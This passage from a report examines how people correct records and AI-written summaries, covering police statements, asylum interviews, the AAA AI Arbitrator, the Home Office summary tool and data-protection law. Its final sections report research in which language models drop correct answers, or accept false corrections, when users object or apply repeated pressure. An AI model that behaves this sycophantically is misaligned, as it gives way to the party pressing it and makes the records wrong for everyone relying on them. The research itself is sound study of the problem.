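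All 15 witnesses had signed their statements as accurate, but every statement contained errors, so a signature does little to guarantee accuracy. The paper doesn't establish whether the witnesses read the statements, heard the officer read them aloud, or signed without doing either. Its results therefore can't show how often witnesses who check a statement notice the errors.

The published counts add up to 3,572 details across the interviews and statements. The officers left out 520 of them (15%), added 252 that the witness had not mentioned (7%) and distorted 209 (6%). The statements contradicted the witness on another ten. The statements varied widely in quality. One left out 43 of 83 details, another left out only 2 of 343, and a single statement accounted for 105 of the additions.

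Some of the changes would matter in court. "Few of the lads" became a "gang of youths". A witness who couldn't hear what people were saying signed a statement claiming to recall the conversation. Another statement included the sentence "There were no obstructions to my view", though the witness had not mentioned obstructions. English police learn a checklist for identification evidence that includes obstructions, so the officer may have added what a good statement ought to contain. A language model that has learned what witness statements usually look like could make the same mistake.

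The interviews date from an evaluation published in 2001, although Milne and colleagues argue that practice has barely changed since. Their data do not cover agreeing the written statement with the witness, but a newer experiment does. In *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements* (Walsh, Areh and colleagues, 2022), 30 professional investigators each interviewed a mock witness who had just watched a short film of a crime or similar incident. The investigators then wrote statements and agreed the contents with the witnesses. All but one of the statements differed from what the witness had said, and no witness contested the inaccuracies when the interviewer read the statement back.

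That is even lower than the 15% detection rate among people who listened to altered transcripts in the laboratory. Most of the mock witnesses were colleagues of the interviewers and had nothing at stake, so they may have noticed some errors and left them uncorrected. The error count also included any omitted detail, however trivial.

Walsh and colleagues could also compare the statements with the films, so they could measure the accuracy of the summaries separately from the truth of the accounts. On average, about 88% of the details that witnesses gave were correct, and the statements reproduced about 87% of what witnesses said. Witnesses' mistakes and what the statements failed to reproduce together reduced the figure to 77%. Even a perfect read-back could have fixed only the problems in the statements, because the witnesses believed their own mistakes.

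The combined figure was 82% for interviewers whose technique the researchers rated as adequate or better and 65% for the rest. This is only a correlation, and the less skilled interviewers may have had witnesses with worse memories. But since none of the read-backs fixed anything, the effort might have been better directed at the people writing the statements.

A record can also mislead when nearly every sentence in it is true. *A Comparison of US Police Interviewers' Notes with their Subsequent Reports* (Gregory, Schreiber Compo and colleagues, 2011) examined what 13 US investigators wrote about a witness interview. The information in their notes was 98% accurate, and they carried 94% of it over to their reports correctly. Yet the reports left out 40% of the information relevant to the crime. A witness who checked whether each sentence in such a report was right would find almost nothing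 to change.

Recording the interview makes such omissions discoverable, but only if somebody compares the recording with the text. English police have to record interviews with suspects, which are then transcribed, often with long passages summarised. *For the Record*, a study by linguists, found no established procedure for checking these transcripts in one police force. One transcript contained the words "he met someone knew", which could mean that he met someone new or someone he knew. In another, a suspect said that if there was enough evidence, he would put his hands up and say "yeah I've done it". The transcriber had put those last words in a separate box, where they could be read as an unconditional confession.

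Even a careful transcript can change the impression a person makes. When 30 people heard part of a murder suspect's interview and another 30 read a detailed transcript of it, the readers thought he was more nervous and less likely to be telling the truth. The suspect could not have prevented this harm by checking the transcript for wrong words, because he would have found none.

### Asylum interviews and read-back

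European Union law gives asylum applicants an explicit chance to correct their interview records. Under the Asylum Procedures Directive of 2013, the authority must make a thorough report or a transcript of every interview. Before it decides, it must inform the applicant of the contents, through an interpreter if necessary, and allow comments on mistranslations and misunderstandings. The authority then normally asks the applicant to confirm that the text is correct. If the applicant refuses, the authority records the reasons and can still decide the case. A regulation that replaced these rules in June 2026 also makes audio recording compulsory.

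The timing and scope are both right. Applicants comment before the decision, and they can correct the record of what they said without having to prove that it was true. But the rules don't require governments to count the comments, so they don't provide a take-up rate to compare with the medical ones.

Read-back through an interpreter can miss translation errors. The Russian word *ruka* means both "hand" and "arm". Suppose an applicant says that a guard burned his *ruka*, meaning his hand, but the interpreter says "arm" and the official writes that down. When the interpreter reads the report back in Russian, the applicant hears *ruka*, the word he used, and signs. If a doctor later finds a scar on his hand and none on his arm, the report seems to contradict him. Only a recording, and a second interpreter who listens to it, would reveal the error.

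The United States has a faster procedure at its borders, called *expedited removal*. Officers can order people who lack valid papers to leave without a hearing, unless they say they are afraid to return or want asylum. An officer questions the traveller and records the questions and answers in a sworn statement. The regulations require the traveller to read the statement or hear it read, and to sign or initial every page and every correction.

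The US Commission on International Religious Freedom, a federal advisory body, had researchers watch hundreds of these interviews for its *Report on Asylum Seekers in Expedited Removal* (2005). The statements were not word-for-word transcripts, though they looked like them. Some included questions that the officer had never asked, and many recorded that the officer had given the traveller information when the officer had not. The travellers had signed them anyway. Someone who has just got off a long flight, faces an armed officer and doesn't know what an asylum claim requires is poorly placed to object that the statement includes a question the officer never asked.

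### How a signature counts against the signer

A person who signs a faulty record may be worse off than one who never saw it. If the witness who couldn't hear the conversation says so in court, the defence lawyer can produce her signed statement that she recalls it and ask whether she was lying then or is lying now. Because she signed the statement, the officer's error now looks like her own inconsistency. Walsh and colleagues warn that lawyers may use such differences to discredit a witness. She may also reread the statement before the trial, as Milne and colleagues point out, and come to remember what it contains.

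Omissions do the same damage. If an applicant says at a hearing that soldiers beat her brother, but her border statement doesn't mention a brother, a judge may conclude that she added him to strengthen her claim. The Commission found that immigration judges were relying on border statements in this way, although officers had not designed them to record a whole asylum claim. A 2005 US law lets judges base a credibility finding on any inconsistency, even one that isn't central to the claim, though they must consider the circumstances in which the person made the statement. In *Ramsameachire v. Ashcroft* (2004), a federal appeals court had already told judges to examine the reliability of an airport interview record before holding it against someone. Relevant points include whether the record is a full transcript or a summary, and whether the applicant understood the questions.

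Objecting to a record also carries risks. At the Michigan hospitals, every request and reply became part of the patient's permanent record. This is good practice because it preserves both versions, but after one patient disputed a note about demanding narcotics, a clinician added to her file that she "continues to request changes". A later doctor may read that as further evidence that she is a difficult patient.

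Suppose the tenant ticks the box to confirm a summary that omits the date of her email, then tells the adjudicator at a hearing that she sent it on 13 November. If confirming made the summary her own statement, the landlord could argue that she had invented the date. If the scheme treats her form as the authority and the summary only as a guide to it, the adjudicator can check the date on the form. Applicants whose interviews nobody recorded have no equivalent original to check. The scheme should tell the tenant which rule applies before she ticks the box.

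### Who uses the right to correct

The medical surveys have the best data on who finds errors. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 25.6% of people with a master's or doctoral degree had found a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those with a high school education or less. Among people who spoke English at home, 21.5% had found one, compared with 11.4% of those who spoke a language other than English or Spanish. After adjusting for age, health, education and how many notes people had read, speakers of these other languages were still 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake. Only 75 Spanish speakers took part, too few to support any conclusion about them.

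Patients who speak less English probably report fewer errors because they miss more of them or hesitate to call something an error, not because doctors write better notes about them. Among people who work in health care, 30.9% had found a mistake, against 19.4% of everyone else, which suggests how much knowledge of the subject matters. If both groups' notes were equally faulty and the health workers caught every mistake, the others overlooked more than a third of theirs. Health workers may read more closely or apply stricter standards, but they presumably miss some errors too. Similarly, someone in a rent dispute may need to know about the 14-day rule to spot an error in how their case is represented.

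Yet four in five patients overall felt confident or very confident that they could find mistakes in their notes. So asking parties whether they feel able to check a summary is a poor way to find out who needs help.

The patterns are different among people who go on to request a correction. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear differences by education or income after accounting for other factors. People who used their online record at least ten times a year had about three times the odds of requesting a correction as those who used it once or twice. But only 125 people in the study had made a request, so it could have missed sizeable differences, and it included too few people with limited English to analyze them separately. In Michigan, women made 68% of the requests but were 55% of the patients, and requesters were on average about ten years older than other patients.

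In Uppsala, people who mentioned mental health care were 11% of the commenters but wrote 30% of the comments. A few persistent users can take up much of a scheme's time, but they may have more errors to report. In the Swedish survey, people who had used mental health care found more errors than other patients did and rated them as more important.

The evidence on legal help is less direct. The 2005 Commission report found that about 25% of asylum seekers in expedited removal who had a lawyer won their case, compared with 2% of those without one. Lawyers tend to accept stronger cases, which explains some of the difference, and the figures don't measure how often a lawyer corrected a statement. But a lawyer knows which omissions could damage a case and can ask for the file. Travellers usually have no lawyer with them when they sign at the border.

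If the people with the least education, English or legal help correct the fewest errors, a correction step can improve the average summary while widening the gap between parties. The office may not notice, because the groups with the most uncorrected errors will send the fewest correction requests.

### Errors that nobody reports

If two benefits offices each write 1,000 summaries and each receive 30 valid requests for correction, their complaint statistics look identical even if one office made 40 errors and the other made 300. In the terms used earlier, the share of summaries that draw a valid request is *e·r·d*, the error rate times the response rate times the detection rate, and no amount of data on requests alone can separate the three. Requests could fall because the summaries improved, or because the office moved the link for requesting corrections to a less visible part of its website.

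The credit and medical figures may all overstate or understate how many people have errors in their records. When 21% of patients report a mistake, the true share with an error in their notes could be higher, because some patients miss errors, or lower, because some report entries that are correct. The Geisinger pharmacists partly checked for this by phoning patients about the changes they had requested, but had no reason to phone patients who had approved a wrong medication list.

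An independent check has to start from the source record, whether or not anybody complained. Milne and colleagues did this with their 15 recordings. Bell and colleagues cite a similar medical study that sent actors with hidden recorders to see doctors and found that some of what the doctors recorded in their notes had not happened at the visit. An office with AI summaries could draw a random sample every month, have a reviewer compare each summary with the transcript, and only then look up which errors the party had reported. That would give the office the error rate and the share of errors that parties report. If the reviewer also marked whether each error helped or hurt the party, the office could see how many of the helpful errors went unreported.

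## AI case summaries in use: arbitration, asylum and social work

The American Arbitration Association shows its AI-written case summaries to the parties before the decision, but the Home Office does not. Neither appears to have published a test of what difference this makes, but their rules and pilot results give some idea of which steps between an error and its correction are likely to fail.

### How a case runs through the AI Arbitrator

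The American Arbitration Association launched the AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes and later opened it to commercial ones. Both sides have to agree to use it. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the human arbitrator's fee as well as administration. A case then goes through these stages:

1. The claimant files a statement, evidence and legal authorities. The respondent has ten business days to answer, and the claimant has another ten to reply.
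2. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and each side confirms or edits the summaries of its own material.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with the positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties comment on it.
4. The human arbitrator reads this account and the comments, then reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues.
5. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator gives it feedback on the analysis.
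6. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

The parties see nothing from the last three stages except the signed award.

Suppose a subcontractor claims $60,000 for extra concrete work and says that the main contractor approved it by email on 4 March. If the AI's summary mentions the email but not the approval, she can restore it in stage 2. If the timeline omits the approval again, she can say so in stage 3. But if the AI concludes in stage 5 that nobody approved the work in writing, she can't object, because she never sees the analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching such errors. The draft award's citations to the record help the arbitrator check its contents, but they don't help with finding evidence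 it omits.

Her corrections are still useful at the later stages, because the system that summarised her email also drafts the award. A mistake in the summary may mean the AI has misread the file, so the arbitrator has a reason to check the draft for the same mistake. It is less clear whether the AI takes her comments into account, since the association describes them as feedback for the human arbitrator.

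### What the rules promise

The right to comment first appeared as Rule R-6(e) in the American Arbitration Association's rules of November 2025. It lets parties "review and comment on" the AI's summaries of their claims, evidence, exhibits and legal authority. The association moved it to R-6(g) in February 2026 but kept the wording. The rule doesn't mention editing, which the association's website offers in stage 2, and it doesn't clearly cover the account of the whole case in stage 3. A party could therefore lose either feature without the rules changing.

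The February amendments did improve the timing by having the AI draft the award only after the feedback stage. The November rules had it draft the award after the submission period and didn't mention the parties' feedback at that point. The new order is better for accuracy because, if the AI drafted first, the arbitrator would have to work out which parts of the draft each comment affected, and might be reluctant to rework a finished text.

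The rules also don't require the arbitrator to answer a comment or give a reason for rejecting it, and they don't give the other side a chance to reply. If the subcontractor comments that the contractor approved the work "in full", the contractor may not get to point out that the email approved only half of it. In the earlier arithmetic, a second checker was worth having because each side could answer the other's requests.

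The subcontractor would also struggle to find out what happened to her comment. The American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, a podcast episode with its chief operating officer, says the arbitrator can see the parties' feedback. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the arbitrator as reviewing it before settling the structure of the award. But the award is due within five business days of the end of the feedback stage, and neither side may later call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify about the case. A party can buy copies of the case documents, except those the association considers privileged or confidential. Another law firm, Travers Smith, noted that the association had not said if it would tell parties whether the human arbitrator had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision.

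In other respects, the scheme's conditions for a correction step are about as good as they could be. Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, explained in the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* that the scheme began with documents-only cases partly because the AI wouldn't have to process testimony or transcripts of it. The source record is therefore complete, and both sides already have it. The parties are businesses, many with lawyers who know which facts matter. They will probably notice more errors than the students and patients in earlier studies did, so good results here wouldn't show that the same procedure works for an unrepresented tenant.

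### The claim that parties who feel heard accept losing

The AI summarizes its understanding of a party's claims, with the evidence and law behind each, and asks the party whether it has understood correctly. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, expects these summaries to prevent mistakes. She also argues that people who feel heard and understood will accept a bad result and still gain confidence in the process. She made the same argument in an interview for McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*. McKinsey, a consulting firm, helped build the tool.

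McCormack based this prediction on research on courts and other procedures, and made it in the podcast before the AI Arbitrator had opened. The experiments on voice give it some support, but a party to a documents-only arbitration has already had a say by filing a statement. The AI adds its own account of the party's case, which those experiments didn't test. That account could well help, but it could also annoy a party who has paid $2,500 and finds that the AI has missed the main point.

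McCormack's example from her time as a judge is more about accuracy. Parties would complain to her court that the lower court had not ruled on their third issue. Letting parties check a list of the issues before the decision should make such omissions rarer. The association could test this by counting the issues that parties add to the list and the awards that omit an issue.

She also suggested that the AI could help a party whose claim "wasn't perfectly pled". This would be good for a small firm without a lawyer, but it blurs the difference between correcting a summary and adding a new argument. Suppose a subcontractor complains about late payment in her statement but doesn't ask for interest, and the AI lists a claim for interest. If the subcontractor confirms the summary, the arbitrator receives a claim for interest that the contractor hasn't answered. The rules limit the arbitrator to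 what the parties submitted, so the contractor would have a good objection, provided he learned of the change in time.

### What the association has and hasn't published

Few people seem to have used the AI Arbitrator in its first months. It had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel, partly because both sides have to agree to it. Simson (2026) reported that month in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to try it.

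The association's website now cites "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of 35% or more in construction disputes. The American Arbitration Association gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. Since the figures are identical, the website appears to be repeating the test results, though they may also have held up in real cases. McCormack predicted a much larger time saving in the McKinsey interview, saying that the tool would resolve cases at least twice as fast.

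The American Arbitration Association doesn't appear to have published how many cases the AI Arbitrator has handled, how often parties edit the summaries, or what parties think of the process. Its *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey of arbitration professionals, not parties to AI Arbitrator cases, in which regular users of AI trusted it much more than non-users did. The survey can't show that using AI creates trust, because people who trust AI are more likely to use it.

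The platform must already hold much of the data needed to measure summary accuracy, because the parties make their edits and comments there. But a low edit rate, like a low number of complaints, could mean either that the summaries are good or that the parties checked them carelessly, so the association would also need an independent check of a random sample.

These measurements will matter more if the caseload grows. McCormack said the association administers about half a million cases a year and could handle ten times as many with the tool. Without many more arbitrators, each would have less time per file and might rely more on the summaries.

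### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office tool has no correction step, but the ministry has published more about its tool's errors than the association has about its own. The pilot ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. Officials with the tool logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without it logged 95. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and officials with a summary took 23 minutes less on average to review them, a saving of 32%. These figures imply that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it.

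It isn't clear how the summaries saved 23 minutes. If officials still read every page, as the minister Norris says they must, the summary must have helped them read faster or saved them from rereading. That is plausible, because officials described it as a reminder of what a claim was about. But some may have skimmed the transcript because they had the summary, in which case its errors would matter more. The times, which officials logged themselves, aren't enough to establish which explanation is right.

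Critics often point out that specialists removed 9% of the pilot's summaries beforehand, and that 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest. The second figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey had only 26 responses and 23% is six people. Only 11 respondents (42%) thought that the summary gave the right amount of information. After the second phase only six people answered, and the Home Office left their answers out.

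The summaries also lacked references to the transcript. The designers left these out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said that this limited how much time the summaries saved. It must have made errors harder to find too, because an official who doubts a sentence in the summary has to search up to 50 pages for its source. An applicant given the chance to correct the summary would need references even more.

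In interviews, none of the officials thought that the summary had influenced their decision, or that it could, but they would have been unlikely to notice if it had. Suppose an applicant mentions on page 31 that soldiers came back to his house a second time, and the summary describes only one visit. An official who skims page 31 decides on the basis of one visit without realizing the summary has influenced her.

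The tool went into regular use in April 2026. A member of Parliament had asked what the ministry was doing to stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. Norris replied that the tool was only an aid and that staff regularly checked the quality of interviews and decisions. He said the ministry was setting up ways to evaluate the tool and collect feedback, as it had for its AI search tool, where staff can report errors to a dedicated inbox. He didn't mention having specialists check every summary first, as they did in the pilot. If no one does those checks now and the error rate is the same, about one summary in eleven reaches an official with a fault that the specialists would have caught.

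According to Alsherif and Deen, officials don't have to check the AI's output against the original material. This is compatible with what the minister told Parliament, because an official can read both the transcript and the summary without comparing them line by line, and so not notice that the summary has dropped a visit by soldiers. Alsherif and Deen also report that the tool uses GPT-4o, which was already two years old when the full rollout began, and that the ministry has refused to disclose the instructions it gives the model. Outsiders therefore can't run the same instructions on sample transcripts to measure the error rate.

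The table compares the two schemes.

| | AI Arbitrator | Asylum Case Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Material summarised | Written submissions and exhibits | Interview transcripts |
| Consent | Both sides must agree | Nobody asks the applicant |
| Party sees the summary before the decision | Yes | No |
| Party can ask for changes | Yes | No |
| References to the source record | In the draft award | None in the pilot |
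| Published error rate for summaries | None found | 9% in the pilot |

### The legal opinion on the asylum tool

The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson set out the legal case against the tool in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026), an 84-page opinion. The immigration news service EIN summarises it in *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*.

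The barristers' argument about procedural fairness bears most directly on a correction step. English judges have developed rules of fair procedure that public bodies must follow even where no statute mentions them, and what they require depends on what is at stake. The barristers argue that a wrong asylum decision is so serious that applicants have a right to know that AI is involved and how, and to receive the summaries. They think this argument is strongest for the interview summaries, because the applicant gave the information and is "well-placed to correct" it.

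The barristers also rely on the duty to consider all relevant evidence. An official who reads a summary instead of the transcript may miss something the law requires her to weigh, and an inaccurate summary could lead to a decision based on a material error of fact. A public body must also take reasonable steps to inform itself before it makes an important decision. The barristers think the ministry could breach this duty if it hasn't properly investigated how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions, and whether something other than AI would save as much time.

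If officials read everything in practice, as the government says they do, they have considered the evidence and should notice any error in the summary. This is a weaker answer to the argument about fairness, because a person can have a right to see material that influences a decision even if the decision-maker has other material. A court would probably want to know how officials use the summaries day to day, and the pilot provides little evidence about that.

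A campaign group commissioned this barristers' opinion, partly to help applicants bring challenges, and it is not a judgment. Its premise that applicants are well placed to correct a summary also needs some qualification. An applicant knows what he said, but he may not read English, and the experiments on altered statements suggest that people catch few errors when they only listen. A lawyer with the transcript would do much better. Even an applicant who had checked the transcript would need to see both it and the summary to tell whether the summary was faithful.

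The time needed for a correction step would depend mostly on translation. Saving 23 minutes per case would free about 383 hours over 1,000 cases. If an interpreter spent 15 minutes going through each summary with the applicant, that would take 250 hours, about two-thirds of the time saved. Clerks would also need time to check the correction requests. For applicants with a lawyer, the ministry could send the summary and the transcript together, which would take very little work.

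### Notes on clients and patients

In social work and medicine, AI tools listen to a conversation and draft the professional's note. The usual safeguard is that the professional reads and signs the draft. She took part in the conversation, so she is better placed to spot an invented detail than an adjudicator who sees only the file. But she checks the draft against her own memory and her opinion of the client, who may remember the conversation differently.

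The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed social workers about these tools for its 2026 report *Scribe and prejudice?* Many valued the time the tools saved, but some described serious errors, including a draft that wrongly indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts. If the social worker misses such an error, it can carry over into the client's later assessments.

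Parents in England normally see a social worker's report before a child protection conference and can dispute it there. But by then the report may draw on several AI-drafted notes, and a mother who disputes one sentence has to work out which conversation it came from. A tool could show her each note at the end of the visit, while she and the social worker still remember what she said. She might hesitate to contradict someone who has power over her family, so she would also need a way to comment later.

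The best trials of medical *scribes*, tools that draft doctors' notes, have focused on doctors. In a trial published in 2025 as *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. The main outcome was how much time the doctors spent on notes. Doctors reported that the scribes occasionally made clinically significant errors, but the trial didn't test whether patients could have found them.

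The recording could make disputes about these notes much easier to resolve than disputes about older ones. If a patient says she takes a drug twice a day and the note has "once", anyone can listen to what she said. But if the hospital deletes the recording as soon as the doctor signs the note, perhaps for good privacy reasons, it has only the doctor's word against the patient's. It could instead keep the recording until the patient has had a few weeks to read the note.

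### Whether a summary is data that a person can correct

European data protection law gives people a right to correct records about themselves, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the European Union, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That clearly includes a summary of an asylum interview or a tenant's claim, but mostly excludes a summary of a construction company's claim, because a company isn't a living person. So the businesses in an arbitration would need rules like the association's even if the GDPR applied to them.

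Under Article 16, people can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. Whether data is inaccurate depends on its purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted access to his marked exam script. The EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, but that he couldn't use the right to rectification to correct his wrong answers. A script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer doesn't make it inaccurate. It would be inaccurate if, for example, somebody had mixed up two candidates' papers.

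The same reasoning applies to the tenant's requests. A summary that omits the date on her form is incomplete for its purpose, so she has good grounds for having it restored. If she wrote the wrong date, the form is still an accurate record of what she wrote, and she would have to add a statement to the file. Her claim for two electric heaters is new, so it isn't a correction.

The right may not cover legal analysis. In the earlier case of *YS* (2014), people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the internal memo in which an official had analysed their applications. The Court held that the facts about them in the memo were personal data but the legal analysis was not. On that view, an asylum applicant could correct "soldiers visited once" but not "one visit does not amount to persecution". AI summaries may contain sentences that fall between fact and legal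 analysis. "The applicant's account of the visits is inconsistent" reads like a fact about the interview but is also a judgement about the applicant, and *Nowak* treated an examiner's judgements as personal data.

The right to rectification may also work too slowly to affect the official's decision. People can use it only if they know the record exists, and the organisation usually has a month to respond, which it can extend by two more in complex cases. The GDPR does let someone who disputes the accuracy of data ask the organisation to stop using the data while it checks, which would in effect pause the decision. In immigration cases, however, British law allows the Home Office to refuse both this request and access to the data where granting either would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The exemption doesn't cover the right to rectification, so an applicant could be refused access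 to a summary that he still has the right to correct.

### Rights that depend on how much the AI decides

The right to make representations in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sounds closer to a correction step. It applies to significant decisions that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

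The Home Office can argue that the right doesn't apply because an official decides every asylum claim. That depends on whether the official's involvement is "meaningful". An official who reads and weighs the transcript is clearly involved, while one who reads only the summary makes her own judgement on facts the AI has selected. Even if the right does apply, it concerns representations about the decision and doesn't expressly entitle anyone to check the summary beforehand.

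EU law may take a broader view of automated decisions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. An applicant in an EU country could argue that the same applies to a summary if the decision-maker draws strongly on it. The comparison is imperfect because a low score points to a refusal, whereas a summary can leave out a crucial fact without recommending anything.

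Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain *high-risk* AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The high-risk list includes systems that help authorities examine asylum applications and some that help courts or arbitrators research and interpret facts and law. But the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk, and the provider of a summarising tool might claim that exemption. An applicant could reply that selecting which facts an official reads first is more than preparatory work.

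The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind, including the rules on which systems count as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest. With such a delay, the right could take effect before there are any systems it applies to.

An explanation could still help an applicant who has lost, because it may be how he first learns that AI summarised his interview. He could then ask for the summary, compare it with the transcript and appeal if it left out the soldiers' second visit.

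## Tests and cases of gaming the correction step

Gaming the correction step means asking for a self-serving correction, one that helps the party and makes the record less accurate. A party who wants to win is not necessarily gaming the step. When the tenant asks for 13 November to go back into her summary, the correction helps her but also makes the summary a more accurate account of her form, so her request is honest advocacy.

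Some requests are partly honest. Suppose a contractor paid a subcontractor two weeks late, and the AI's summary lists a "late payment". The contractor asks to change this to "payment delayed by the bank". If his original statement blamed the bank, he can fairly ask the summary to include that explanation. But his wording also drops "late" and presents his explanation as fact. "The contractor paid two weeks late and says that his bank delayed the transfer" would give him everything he is entitled to. If his original statement never mentioned the bank, he is making a new argument, and the subcontractor should have a chance to answer it.

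### Models that give up a correct answer

An office could save staff time by letting the model that wrote the summary also rule on objections to it. The main danger is *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with a user even when doing so makes their answers less accurate. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user simply asked whether they were sure, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

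Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a model responds differently to a competing answer depending on how it is presented. They gave multiple-choice questions to eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, and collected several hundred cases per model in which another model had given a different answer. The model being tested was right in about half of these cases, and the competing answer was right in the rest. They then showed the model the competing answer either as a user's objection or side by side with its own answer, with a request to choose the better one.

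| How the model met the competing answer | Right answers it gave up | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer | 31% | 56% |
| Formal objection, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| Formal objection with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| "Are you sure?", with the other answer | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be", with the other answer | 76% | 93% |

These are averages over the eight models. Models gave up more right answers when a user presented the reasoning than when they compared the two answers side by side with the same reasoning, though GPT-4o mini was an exception. A bare assertion was the most persuasive. A model may treat "The answer should be C" more as an instruction than as an argument, which would explain part of the effect. But a party who writes "The date should be 3 November" in a comment box uses the same phrasing.

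These percentages can serve as rough estimates of the shares of good and bad requests that a scheme would accept. If a model responded to requests as these models did to bare assertions, the error rate in the earlier example of 1,000 summaries would rise from 9.0% to about 9.9%. If it responded as they did to the side-by-side comparison, the rate would be about 8.9%, which is almost no improvement. The estimates are rough because the models were answering exam questions and had no source record to consult.

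Objections can also make a model more accurate. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small open models that their answer didn't seem right and asked if they were sure. If a model starts with a share *a* of right answers, corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones and gives up a share *k* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

*(1 − a)c − ak*,

so objections help when *a* is below *c / (c + k)*. This is the accuracy condition for a scheme in which every party objects, whether or not the summary is wrong. One model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and gave up 13.6% of its right ones, which puts the break-even point at 76%. It had started at 66%, so the objections raised its accuracy, by 5.7 points.

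Objections don't necessarily harm a summariser that starts out 91% right, because *c* and *k* also change with the task. On easier questions, Qwen3-4B started at 86% and gave up only 3.6% of its right answers, and the objections still helped. An agency would have to measure both rates on its own summaries.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports the opposite result, that challenges without content turn correct answers into wrong ones and don't fix wrong answers. The length of the model's reply may explain some of the disagreement. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 43.2% when it could use up to 1,024. An agency that wants its model to handle objections well should therefore not shorten the model's replies to save money.

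A model's confidence in an answer offers little protection against a false correction. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text seldom dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version trained further as an assistant did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these assistants dropped high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. Most requests to correct a fact do name an alternative, such as another date.

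### Newer models under repeated pressure

A determined party may object more than once. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user hold ten-turn conversations with eight widely used models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Across 390 scenarios, the user repeated requests, mentioned personal experience or status, or pushed back. An AI judge marked a conversation as a failure if, for example, the model changed a supported position without new evidence or gave unearned praise. The failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of them.

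These rates overstate how often models give way in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke failures and, where they could, kept versions that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. Simply adding an instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini's from 64.4% to 7.4%. With or without the instruction, all the models passed the test of changing their position when the user produced good new evidence. In Lee's experiment, however, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference, so the effect of such instructions may depend on the model.

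In a separate set of 110 scenarios about users' feelings and circumstances, the accuracy instruction made models more likely to misrepresent or dismiss what users had said about their own experience. This happened in 15% of conversations on average, up from 2%. If an asylum applicant objects that a summary plays down her fear, a model under this instruction could respond firmly and play it down further. A longer instruction, which also asked for proportionate warmth, avoided this side effect in the four models tested and still cut sycophancy by roughly half or more. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the longer instruction on their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

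### Why the author of the summary is a poor judge of objections

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. If the tenant objects in the conversation where the model wrote her summary, she is in the position of the user whose approval the training rewarded, and the landlord is absent. The earlier summary is also still in the conversation, and the model may check her objection against it without rereading her form.

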